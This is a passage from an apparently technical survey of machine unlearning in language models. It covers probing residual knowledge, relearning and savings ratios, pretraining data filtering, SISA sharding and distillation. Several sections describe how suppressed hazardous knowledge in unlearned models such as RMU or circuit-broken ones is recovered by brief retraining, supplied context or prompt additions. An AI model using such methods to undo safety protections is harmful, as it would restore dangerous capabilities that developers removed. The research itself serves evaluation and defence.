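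The individual figures are less reliable than two decimal places suggest. Every method started from the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total in each row. The totals instead rise from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so at least one of them is off by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than the difference in residual knowledge between any two neighbouring rows. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy because it was the same in all three families.

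### Reading the label or reading the fact

Residual knowledge, as measured here, is about whether a text belongs to the forget set, not what the text says. The original model trained on all 200 TOFU authors, so a probe can identify the ones to be forgotten only by recognising them or their questions. It could do that without access to facts about them, such as their birthplaces. Goel and colleagues note that they studied only membership and leave specific attributes to later work.

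A probe might also detect membership for reasons unrelated to retained facts. A retrained model was trained on some authors and not others, and may process the unfamiliar ones differently. In the scrambled model from the Halvorsen example, noise appears exactly when a question concerns her, so a probe could detect the label from the noise even though her birthplace is hidden. Neither effect seems to have mattered much in this experiment, since the retrained model and RMU had the lowest scores, but that may not hold in other experiments.

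RMU's good score should be treated with particular caution. In the experiment with random birthdays, retraining brought back much of what RMU had apparently removed, but little of what gradient difference had. Here RMU does better than gradient difference, though the datasets differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But RMU works by disrupting activations, so a test that reads activations will naturally favour it.

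The same paper uses the probes as a safeguard. When both probes confidently place a question in the forget set, the system declines to answer. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 with little loss of the model's other abilities. In this report's terms, the safeguard is a filter, so it adds suppression on top of whatever the unlearning removed.

### Ten models that never saw an aeroplane

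In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) had a full set of models that were never trained on the class to be forgotten, which studies of large language models usually lack. They worked mainly with a small image classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, ships and birds. Retraining it ten times, leaving out one class each time, took about an hour on a single GPU.

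They distinguish output forgetting, in which an unlearned model's predictions match those of retrained models, from representation forgetting, in which its activations match too. To compare activations, they use centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar the activations for each pair of images are in one model, does the same for the other model, and compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change the score, which avoids one of the problems with comparing weights.

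Retrained models also differ from one another, so the comparison needs a normal range. For images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84, and all seven unlearning methods scored below that range. The table shows the five methods that brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or almost zero without severely damaging the rest of the model. The last column comes from a linear probe trained on the layer before the output, with labelled images from all ten classes.

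| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.63 | 83.4% |

The retrained model's 45.1% is the most useful figure for judging probes. That model had never seen the forgotten class, yet a probe on its activations recognised the class far more often than the 10% expected by chance. The probe learned from labelled examples, and features the model had developed for the other classes evidently helped. If removal required a probe to do no better than chance, even a model that never had the data would fail. Judged against the retrained model instead, SCRUB passes, but the other four methods in the table clearly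 don't.

The two measures of activations give conflicting results about which methods work. POUR-P is among the most similar to the retrained models but has the highest probe accuracy. SCRUB has almost the same probe accuracy as a retrained model but is less similar to the retrained models than the original model was. The choice of layer also matters. POUR-P changes only the layer before the output, so all the earlier layers still compute exactly what they did before unlearning.

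A model's activations can also differ from a retrained model's without containing the removed knowledge. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can have different activations but identical outputs, by adding to the activations a fixed list of numbers that the output step ignores. In a language model, such a shift could mark every question about Halvorsen without containing anything about where she was born. A relearning test with five images of the missing class also supports this distinction. The Amnesiac model was the least similar to the retrained ones in the table, but it did not relearn the class in any of three runs. SSD and POUR-D probably did leave something useful behind, because their models relearned the class, usually in 15 to 35 rounds of training, while the retrained models that relearned it took 44 to 48.

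The study covers only the removal of whole classes from image models. Its method could apply to facts that a language model learned during fine-tuning, where retraining is practical, but not to facts it learned during its original training.

### Aligned and scattered activations

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) examine how a model's activations are arranged for signs that it knows a subject, rather than trying to read the fact itself. They give the model a question and answer about Harry Potter, then the same text with invented names, such as Alex Ryden for Harry Potter. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first should cancel the grammar and leave what the model associates with the real names.

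They hypothesize that these differences point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. To measure this, they divide about 100 differences into ten batches, average each batch, scale the averages to the same length and compute the mean squared distance between them. The score is 0 if all ten averages point the same way and 2 if they are all at right angles to each other. The test doesn't need a retrained model or a copy of the model from before unlearning.

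In all ten language models tested, none of which had trained on TOFU, the score was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. At layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, it was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors, but in one of the ten models the scores were close, at 1.12 and 1.15.

How well the test works depends on the layer. The average gap at layer 18 was about 0.6, but it doubled to 1.2 when Peleg and colleagues chose the layer that separated the two subjects best. A related measure separated them most strongly of all at its best layer, but at layer 18 it gave the wrong direction for two of the ten models. A tester can't choose the layer this way without already knowing the answer. The paper proposes always using the layer 80% of the way through the model, which gave the right direction for all nine models in a follow-up test.

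A more basic weakness of the comparison is that all the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, so the test keeps swapping the same few names. The 100 TOFU questions came at random from 200 authors and probably covered about 80 of them, each with a different name to swap. That alone would tend to scatter the differences, even if the model knew every author well. A second test, on *Star Wars*, doesn't solve this because it also uses a single fictional world. A fairer comparison would use questions about one invented world, or about 80 real authors whom the model knows.

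Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects. In one case, gradient ascent removed all overlap between Llama 3 8B's output and the correct answers but barely changed the scatter score, which suggests suppression. Across all the unlearned models, however, the link between scatter and recoverable knowledge was moderate and inconsistent. Scatter correlated with less recovery under one attack (−0.51), while related measures of spread correlated with more recovery under two others (0.45 and 0.48). A developer who sees the activations scatter after unlearning therefore can't tell from this alone whether the knowledge has become harder or easier to recover.

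### When a probe finds nothing

Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, although other methods can still extract the knowledge. They argue that probes can detect information in the activations but are too weak to detect everything in the weights.

RMU leaves the facts in the later layers, but those layers receive only noise on a hazardous question, so they compute nothing that a probe could read. The facts can reappear in the activations once the noise is removed. In the biology experiment on Llama 3, cancelling RMU's shift restored more than half of the lost score.

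In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of an RMU model and found no meaningful information about the answers to WMDP's biology questions. They interpret this as robust removal, but the retraining results for RMU make that hard to accept. With another method, ELM, the probes' results depended on the prompt. Changing the questions without adding any biology made the answers readable again and raised the model's own accuracy to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%.

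Activations exist only for texts the model has been given, and nobody can test every text. A probe that fails to find the knowledge therefore supports a claim of absence only for the prompts tested.

### When a probe finds too much

A successful probe can also mislead, because the answer may come from the prompt or the probe's own training rather than the model's memory. For example, a multiple-choice question contains the correct option, and a question about Halvorsen contains a Norwegian-looking surname. One control is to train the same probe on a network with the same structure but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry traces of the prompt, so any success the probe has there comes from the prompt and the probe's training.

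However, an untrained network can't show how much general knowledge contributes. "Bergen" is easier to read from a model that has learned about surnames and cities than from a random network, even if the model never saw Halvorsen's profile. The right baseline is a model trained on everything except the forget set, such as the one that gave 45.1% in the image experiment. Where no such baseline exists, the tester has to choose facts that nobody could guess.

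The probe may also have learned the answers during its own training. If a tester puts some of a TOFU author's questions in the probe's training set and others in the test set, the probe can memorise which label goes with which name. The tester should instead keep all of an author's questions in the same set. The tester can also check for memorisation by repeating the test with random labels, such as an arbitrary city for each author. If the probe still does well on the test questions, it is memorising names.

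Testing on held-out facts follows the same logic as Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Training a probe on other novelists' birthplaces can teach it how the model represents cities, but not where Halvorsen was born. If the probe reads Valparaíso from the model's activations for her, and also reads the correct birthplaces for many other held-out novelists, the information must have come from the model's weights. The bounds in bits from the retraining test apply here too.

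A reader with no training of its own avoids the problem of memorising. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used one to rank all the possible next words at each layer of a model unlearned with gradient ascent. The first key word of the correct answer rose quickly in the middle layers and still ranked high in the final layers, so this is a case of weak unlearning, not of an answer that appears and then disappears. However, this kind of reader can miss a lot, because a layer may represent a fact in a form that doesn't yet resemble any particular word.

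### Whether the model uses it

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. A tester can check by changing the activations and observing the output. Suppose a probe identifies Valparaíso as Halvorsen's birthplace from the model's activations for her name. The tester shifts those activations in the direction that the probe associates with Lima and asks which country she was born in. If the answer changes from Chile to Peru, the model relies on something close to what the probe detects.

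A change like this adds information about Lima, so it can't show that the model would have supplied Valparaíso by itself. A change that removes something is more convincing, as when Shone and Dunlap restored correct answers by cancelling a shift in the activations.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may not use the signal that the probe detected, or it may have a second way to produce the same answer, as Hochman and colleagues found for many facts.

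Whether the model uses the information matters to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave. Someone in Halvorsen's position may not care, because anyone with the weights can run the probe and read her birthplace, even if the model never uses it.

### When absence is good evidence

A probe's failure is evidence of removal only if the same probe would have found the fact had it been present. The tester should first confirm that the probe succeeds on the original model with the same held-out questions. Probes should then score no higher on the unlearned model than on a model never trained on the fact. This should hold at every layer, for several wordings of each question, and for both linear and more flexible probes. If a more flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the fact is still present in a different form.

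Even a result that passes all these checks is weak evidence of absence for methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU, because the disruption can make every method of reading the activations fail. The tester would have to undo the disruption without supplying any answers, by cancelling the shift in activations or retraining on unrelated facts, and then probe again. The evidence is stronger when activations on the unlearned topic look normal, as they would if the model processed Halvorsen's name like that of any other unfamiliar novelist. Nothing obvious then prevents the later layers from retrieving her birthplace, so a failure to find it is more likely to mean that it is absent.

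Probes have an advantage over retraining for the hardened model, which its developer trained to resist further training. Retraining might fail to restore her birthplace simply because of this resistance. A probe doesn't change the model's weights, so resistance to training doesn't affect it. If the hardened model still computes "Valparaíso" in its middle layers before outputting another city, a probe can detect it there.

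## The cost of getting the knowledge back

Under a fourth definition of removal, knowledge is gone if recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. This definition starts from the idea that a developer who fears misuse may not need every trace of a fact to disappear, as long as recovering it takes more effort than an attacker would put in.

### Recovery cost and savings

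The recovery cost of a piece of knowledge is the least data, computation or effort needed to bring an unlearned model up to a chosen accuracy on it, with a given level of access to the model. It depends heavily on both the access and the accuracy. Someone who can only send questions through a website has fewer options than someone who has downloaded the weights, and reaching 40% on a four-option test takes less work than reaching 80%.

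No experiment can measure exactly the least effort needed to recover the knowledge, because no experiment can test every possible method. An attack that restores the knowledge in 500 training steps shows that 500 steps are enough, but somebody may later find a method that needs only 50.

A recovery cost also means little alone. If an unlearned model regains a set of facts after 50 training steps, that sounds like a failure, but a model that never trained on those facts might also learn them in 50 steps. The tester therefore needs the teaching cost as well, which is the cost of bringing a never-trained model to the same accuracy with the same data:

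Savings ratio = 1 − recovery cost / teaching cost

If recovery takes 50 steps and teaching a model that never had the knowledge takes 1,000, the ratio is 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. The unlearned model needs 95% fewer steps, so it must have kept something useful. If teaching also takes 50 steps, the ratio is zero, and the unlearned model learns the facts no faster than a model that never had them. A negative ratio means that the unlearned model takes more steps to teach.

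The result also depends on whether the training data contain the answers. If they contain neither the answers nor any clue to them, a model that was never taught the answers can't reach the target however long it trains. The amount of training needed to teach it is then infinite, so any successful recovery is a saving of 100%. Deeb and Roger's test is such a case, because it retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others.

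### Ebbinghaus and his lists

The savings ratio has the same form as a measure of human memory that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and recorded how long it took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his formula as:

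Savings after a delay t = (L − L_t) / L

L is the time it first took to learn the list, and L_t is the time it took to relearn it after the delay. After 24 hours Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.337, so relearning took about a third less time than learning. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, with delays of 20 minutes to 31 days.

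Savings can reveal a memory that a recall test would miss. In one experiment, Ebbinghaus read sets of lists a fixed number of times on one day and learned them fully on the next. A set he had not read before took 1,270 seconds to learn on average, or about 32 readings. A set he had read eight times the day before took 1,167 seconds. Eight readings were far too few for him to recite the lists, yet they saved him 103 seconds. Similarly, an unlearned model that scores at chance but relearns quickly probably retains some of the knowledge.

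Murre and Chessa prove that if learning proceeds at a steady rate, savings depend neither on how strong the original memory was nor on how strict the target is. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption closely, but neural networks often learn fast at first and then slow down. Suppose a never-trained model goes from 25% to 60% accuracy in its first 100 steps and needs another 900 to reach 80%. An unlearned model that starts at the 60% point saves all of the steps if the target is 60%, but only 10% of them if the target is 80%. A savings ratio therefore doesn't measure what fraction of the knowledge survived, and a tester should report the whole learning curve, or at least the savings at several targets.

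Psychologists now use the savings method only occasionally. One reason is that people get better at the procedure, which is why Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he started measuring. A model retrained on multiple-choice questions can likewise get better at the format without learning any of the facts. Giving the same training to a model that never learned the facts shows how large that effect is.

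### Relearning in small networks

Retraining a neural network on part of a forgotten set can restore the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network to link 100 pairs of random patterns. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on part of the original set. In the early stages of retraining, the network's recall of the pairs they left out improved almost as much as its recall of the pairs they included, even when they included only ten of the 100.

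The patterns were random, so the ten retrained pairs contained no information about the other 90. Hinton and Plaut argue that the other pairs improved because the network stores each pair across many weights, so retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. In a network with only two weights, for example, the combinations of weights that give the right output for one pair form a line, and those for another pair form a second line. A network that gets both pairs right sits where the lines cross. If a random push moves it away from the crossing, a step back towards one line is more likely than not to bring it closer to the other. The effect disappears if the lines are at right angles.

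Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that fades, so that the network could temporarily cancel the effect of the new pairs and recall the old ones. They weren't studying deletion, but their result is a close precedent for unlearning by fine-tuning, in which the unlearning corresponds to training on the five new pairs.

Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, damaged a network's memory of 100 pairs in the same way, but then trained it on five more new pairs instead of any of the old ones. After one round of this unrelated training, performance on the original pairs had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs. The share fell below half after the fifth round. When random noise had caused the damage, 65.3% of runs improved at first, and the share stayed above half for all 50 rounds.

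Harvey and Stone attribute this to the geometry of networks with many weights, in which the path from a damaged state towards almost any unrelated solution first passes slightly closer to the original one. Their figures show how often performance improved, not by how much. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated training can briefly restore old knowledge, but it doesn't explain why a few unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's score on hazardous biology.

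Relearning can also fail when all the knowledge is still there, so a failure to relearn doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Stone and Jupp studied simple linear networks that partly forget a set of associations and then relearn some of them. *Free-Lunch Learning* proved that relearning some associations tends to restore the others if the weights have drifted at random. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008) later proved that relearning some makes the others worse on average if the weights have all shrunk towards zero by the same factor. Yet this shrinkage is fully reversible. If all the weights have shrunk to 80% of their old values, dividing each one by 0.8 restores every association exactly.

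The evidence from people is mixed. In one study that Stone and Jupp cite, participants learned a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of it, and then improved on all the keys after relearning only some of them. Other studies found no such effect, and showing people part of a list they have learned can even make the rest harder to recall.

### Models that never read the material

It is hard to measure how much training it would take to teach a model something that language models normally learn in their original training, because there is usually no comparison model that lacks that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models for the biology part of WMDP. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered out documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

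The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents, all of which contained several terms from a list of suspicious words. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at about chance when the answer options weren't listed.

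For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, scrambles the model's activations when the unwanted topic comes up. One version also trained the model against simulated attacks on its activations.

The researchers then trained the models on texts about dual-use biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and tested them along the way. The unfiltered model had much of this knowledge from the start. The circuit-broken models scored low at first, but their protection failed early. Filtering protected the models for more than ten times as long as existing methods applied after the original training.

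In a second experiment, which separated the models more clearly, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the text could not have taught the answers, the circuit-broken models must already have had them.

These results allow a rough estimate of the savings ratio. If teaching a filtered model takes at least ten times as long as restoring a circuit-broken one, the circuit-broken model saves at least 90% of the work. O'Brien and colleagues also report that others have consistently undone existing protections within several hundred steps. Compared with 10,000 steps of teaching, recovery in 500 would save 95%. Both figures are approximate because the paper compares learning curves and doesn't report how many steps each model needs to reach the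 same accuracy.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out too much rather than too little, so their models also lacked some harmless biology that would have made the hazardous facts easier to learn. A model that lacked only the hazardous facts would probably learn them faster, so the estimated savings would be smaller. The models are also small by current standards, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the biology questions. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn the same facts.

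### Hard to retrain but still informed

Knowledge can be hard to recover even when none of it has been removed. The developer of the hardened model in the Halvorsen example could simulate retraining attacks and adjust the weights until those attacks stopped working. This would teach the model to resist further training, but its middle layers could still compute "Valparaíso". This seems to have happened with TAR, the fine-tuning-resistant method whose suppressed answers Shone and Dunlap detected.

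One reply is that recovery cost is the minimum over all methods. If a probe or a change to a few dozen neurons reveals the answer, the cost is low, even if retraining works badly. This reply is sound, but it makes the definition much harder to apply, because nobody can try every method. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers which argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks the mechanisms for a harmful ability. Resistance to retraining alone is much weaker evidence.

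The reply also doesn't work for knowledge that is present but very hard to recover by any method. For example, recovering facts hidden behind a long random password could take more resources than any attacker has. Under this definition, those facts would then count as removed, even where the weights still carry information about them.

So far, hardening has rarely worked well enough to make this a practical problem. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

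Comparing how fast a hardened model relearns old facts with how fast it learns new ones can also reveal suppressed knowledge in some hardened models. Suppose a hardened model takes 600 steps to regain a set of facts that a never-trained model learns in 1,000. The savings ratio is only 40%. But if the hardened model needs 3,000 steps to learn new, equally difficult facts on the same subject, it learns slowly in general, and its savings ratio measured against its own learning is 80%. This is closer to Ebbinghaus's method, since he compared his relearning with his own first attempt. This comparison doesn't help if the hardening slows the relearning of old facts more than the learning of new ones.

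### Knowledge that is cheap to teach

Anyone who has the missing material can teach it to a model again, so unless the model has been specially hardened, recovering the knowledge takes no more training than teaching it from scratch. A single fact takes very little training to teach. If a model can learn Halvorsen's birthplace in five steps, even a model that never saw her profile would fail a test that requires recovery to take at least 1,000 steps. The savings ratio is also of little use for a single fact, because relearning in four steps instead of five is a 20% saving that could easily be due to chance.

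However, someone who teaches the model that Halvorsen was born in Valparaíso must already know it. This retraining reveals nothing about her, so we learn little about her privacy from finding that a small amount is enough. A more useful test for a fact like this is to retrain the model on data that leaves the answer out.

Tendencies may also take little training to teach. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas specialist science does and appears in only a small share of documents. If so, the amount of training needed for recovery is a much more useful measure for a large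 body of technical knowledge than for a tone of voice or a birthplace.

### Material supplied with the question

A user can supply knowledge in the prompt that a model no longer stores. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that because of this, even exact unlearning fails to control what a model can do. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger completely but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the concept of a zebra depends on them. A user can then write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

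A model that had never encountered tigers could do the same, so no unlearning method can prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that filters can catch everything, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker may infer from a refusal to explain one particular recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing. They report no experiments, and their argument covers only the control of harmful content. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a company to stop holding their data.

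O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Experts would know the answers, but other people would find the questions hard without the relevant summary and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well once the prompt included the summary. Filtered models with circuit breaking added performed poorly even with the summary in the prompt. In this case suppression protected against the use of supplied information, which the absence of knowledge could not do. But none of the models withstood retraining combined with a supplied summary.

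This kind of recovery takes very little effort in absolute terms, since one paragraph of text is enough. But the unlearned model has no advantage under the savings ratio, because a never-trained model needs the same paragraph. This is the right result, since the knowledge came from the user.

How much this matters for safety depends on how easy the material is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI agents often have search tools and could use them to find and read published material for the user. If the material is scarce, someone who can supply it already has much of what they need. A short definition can still be dangerous because, as the tiger example shows, it can let a model use much other knowledge that the developer had good reason to keep.

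### When the retraining does the teaching

A recovery experiment overstates what a model kept if the retraining supplies some of the missing knowledge. This is Feng and colleagues' main objection to existing tests, including those on TOFU. In psychology, *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) had already drawn the same distinction for small networks, separating recovery, which depends on what the network originally learned, from generalisation, which doesn't. In networks with a middle layer, it found recovery without generalisation, and recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

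The savings ratio accounts for generalisation if a never-trained model is available, because anything the retraining teaches also reduces the amount of training the never-trained model needs. Without such a model, we have to judge from the size of the recovery whether generalisation could explain it. Feng and colleagues cite a result from Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, and 62.4% after retraining on five examples from outside the forget set. The original model had scored 64.4%, so the retraining closed about 94% of the gap, far more than five examples could have taught.

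Feng and colleagues propose that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. They admit that their own ways of measuring this are rough. A budget would at least let readers compare how much information different attacks supply, since an attack that uses five examples is a very different test from one that uses 300 million tokens of relevant text.

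The number of examples needed to recover the knowledge also depends on how much the attacker knows about the unlearning. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with full documents, then retrained each in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. An attacker who doesn't know the format may therefore need more data than a tester who does.

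Yoon, Hong and colleagues found another source of error in a benchmark called BLUR, which had reported that training on text about the forgotten topic restores more knowledge than training on other text. BLUR used one pass through each set of texts, so the larger sets gave the model more training steps. When the researchers allowed every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. In their TOFU experiments, training only a small number of added weights took less compute than training the whole model and restored the names faster.

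Some researchers instead measure how hard knowledge is to recover by the length of the prompt needed to extract it. The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a very short prompt is enough, most of the text must come from the model. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this ratio stayed the same for Harry Potter material after an attempt to unlearn it, so the material was no harder to extract than before.

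They also searched for short additions to WMDP questions that would make the models answer correctly. When the models only had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO made such additions slightly harder to find than for the original model. But when the models had to write out the answer, NPO tended to make them easier to find.

### Why misuse is a question of cost

Many of these problems matter less if the only aim is to prevent misuse. An attacker cares whether this model is the easiest way to get a fact, not whether the weights contain it. Locking knowledge behind an unbreakable password would therefore protect against misuse about as well as removing it. Even a model that was never trained on the knowledge offers little protection if anyone can teach it in an afternoon. This seems right to me as an account of what an attacker wants, but measuring protection against misuse requires a different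 number from the one that tests removal.

The savings ratio measures how much an unlearned model still contributes, but a defence against misuse depends on the attacker's total cost. A model that saves 95% of a $20 job saves the attacker $19. One that saves 30% of $200,000 of expert work saves $60,000, although its lower ratio makes it look much safer.

Training steps are also a poor measure of how hard the knowledge is to recover. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands. The researchers think that good data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material. A truly dangerous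 collection could require much rarer expertise, but nobody yet knows how much of this data an attacker would need.

A recovery cost that deters one attacker may not deter another. If a company has released a model's weights, a single well-funded group can restore the knowledge and share the resulting model, which others then only need to download. The company can't take back the weights if somebody later finds a cheaper method. If it keeps the weights private, attackers can only use the access it gives them, and recovering the knowledge from the same model may be much more expensive.

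The argument based on how much effort recovery takes is weaker for privacy, because someone like Dorian may object to the model holding the accusation at all. However, some legal tests for personal data also refer to effort.

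## Training methods that aim at real removal

Retraining from scratch without the forget set is the safest way to meet the stronger definitions of removal, and most methods that adjust a finished model meet none of them. Researchers have tried to get similar results with less compute, either by organising the original training so that later deletion takes little compute or by changing a finished model much more drastically than ordinary unlearning does.

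### Retraining only the part that saw the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, replace one model with many, using a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data at random into shards, say 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates. To answer a question, the system runs all 20 and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities. If Halvorsen's profile is in shard 7, the developer deletes it and retrains only that shard's model.

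Slicing further reduces retraining. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two, and so on. The developer saves the weights before adding each slice. If the profile is in slice 40 of 50, retraining can start from the weights saved after slice 39.

This procedure is exact because nothing that remains in the system ever depended on the profile. The other 19 models were never trained on shard 7, the saved copy was made before the profile was first used, and the rest of the seventh model's training runs as it would have without the profile. The step that combines the answers must not learn from the training data, which is one reason to use a simple vote. SISA therefore meets the never-trained standard by construction, with ε = 0, although the never-trained model is now a set of 20 models. If no other document hints at Halvorsen's birthplace, the weights contain no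 information about it, so no probe or retraining can recover it.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee fails when people decide whether to request deletion after seeing the published models. If the seventh model reveals whose records are in shard 7, and all of those people request deletion, shard 7 will be empty. That would almost never happen if the developer randomly split the remaining data again. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes the problem in the same way, as a pattern in the shards that a new random split would be unlikely to produce. An observer could use this pattern to distinguish the system from a retrained one. In experiments on three image datasets, adding differential privacy reduced the problem with a modest loss of accuracy.

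With 20 shards and 50 slices, a single deletion request takes, at best, 510 times less work than full retraining. The savings shrink quickly with more requests, since eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up for eight requests on a dataset of customer purchases. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, the speed-up was only 1.36-fold, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each model had learned from a twentieth of the images. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

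These drawbacks are much worse for a large language model. Each of the 20 models would learn from only 5% of the text, and every answer would require running all of them. The developer would also have to store 1,000 sets of weights, or about 16 terabytes for a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and the special training pipelines they require. A widely reported fact would also appear in most of the shards, so removing it would mean retraining nearly all of the models.

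*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds that retraining even one component can interrupt a running service. It adapts SISA to fine-tuning, where the parts to retrain are small. This could remove a profile the model learned in fine-tuning, but not anything it learned from the original training data. With either version of SISA, the developer must split the data and record where each document goes before training begins.

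### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A developer could try to make an ordinary finished model behave exactly like one that was never trained on the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether even near-perfect imitation would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-word probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

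When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only model did, although a comparison of their outputs would have suggested that the removal had worked. The researchers had also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

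All three models behaved almost identically before relearning, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Training that starts from a bilingual model probably reaches a setting that keeps most of the model's Korean and changes only how the model uses it. Training that starts from a random network can't do this, because the network has no Korean to begin with.

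In practice, a developer has no never-trained model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised network to match the suppressed model's probabilities, a process called distillation. They tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes a model towards equal probabilities for all next words on forget-set text. The new networks resisted relearning much better than the suppressed models, and some were nearly as resistant as the never-trained model.

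The result of distillation depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt left the model with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to lose, while RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model.

Distillation limits what can pass into the new network but doesn't block it completely. The new weights depend on the old model only through its probabilities for the texts used in distillation. By the data processing inequality, the new weights can't contain more information about Halvorsen's birthplace than those texts and probabilities do together, but that information may still be enough to identify the birthplace. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearned models they examined still ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones, and a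 network that copies the probabilities closely could copy the ranking too. Her profile might also be among the distillation texts, since the developer doesn't have to sort them.

Distillation therefore doesn't guarantee removal under any of the four definitions. Lee and colleagues tested their models by retraining them and didn't probe their activations, so their evidence concerns how much retraining is needed to recover the knowledge. Distillation has the advantage of needing no preparation before the original training. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and could add an unlearning step first.

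### Starting from damaged weights

Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. They call this UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). The damaged weights are:

w_damaged = (1 − α) × w_suppressed + α × β × random weights

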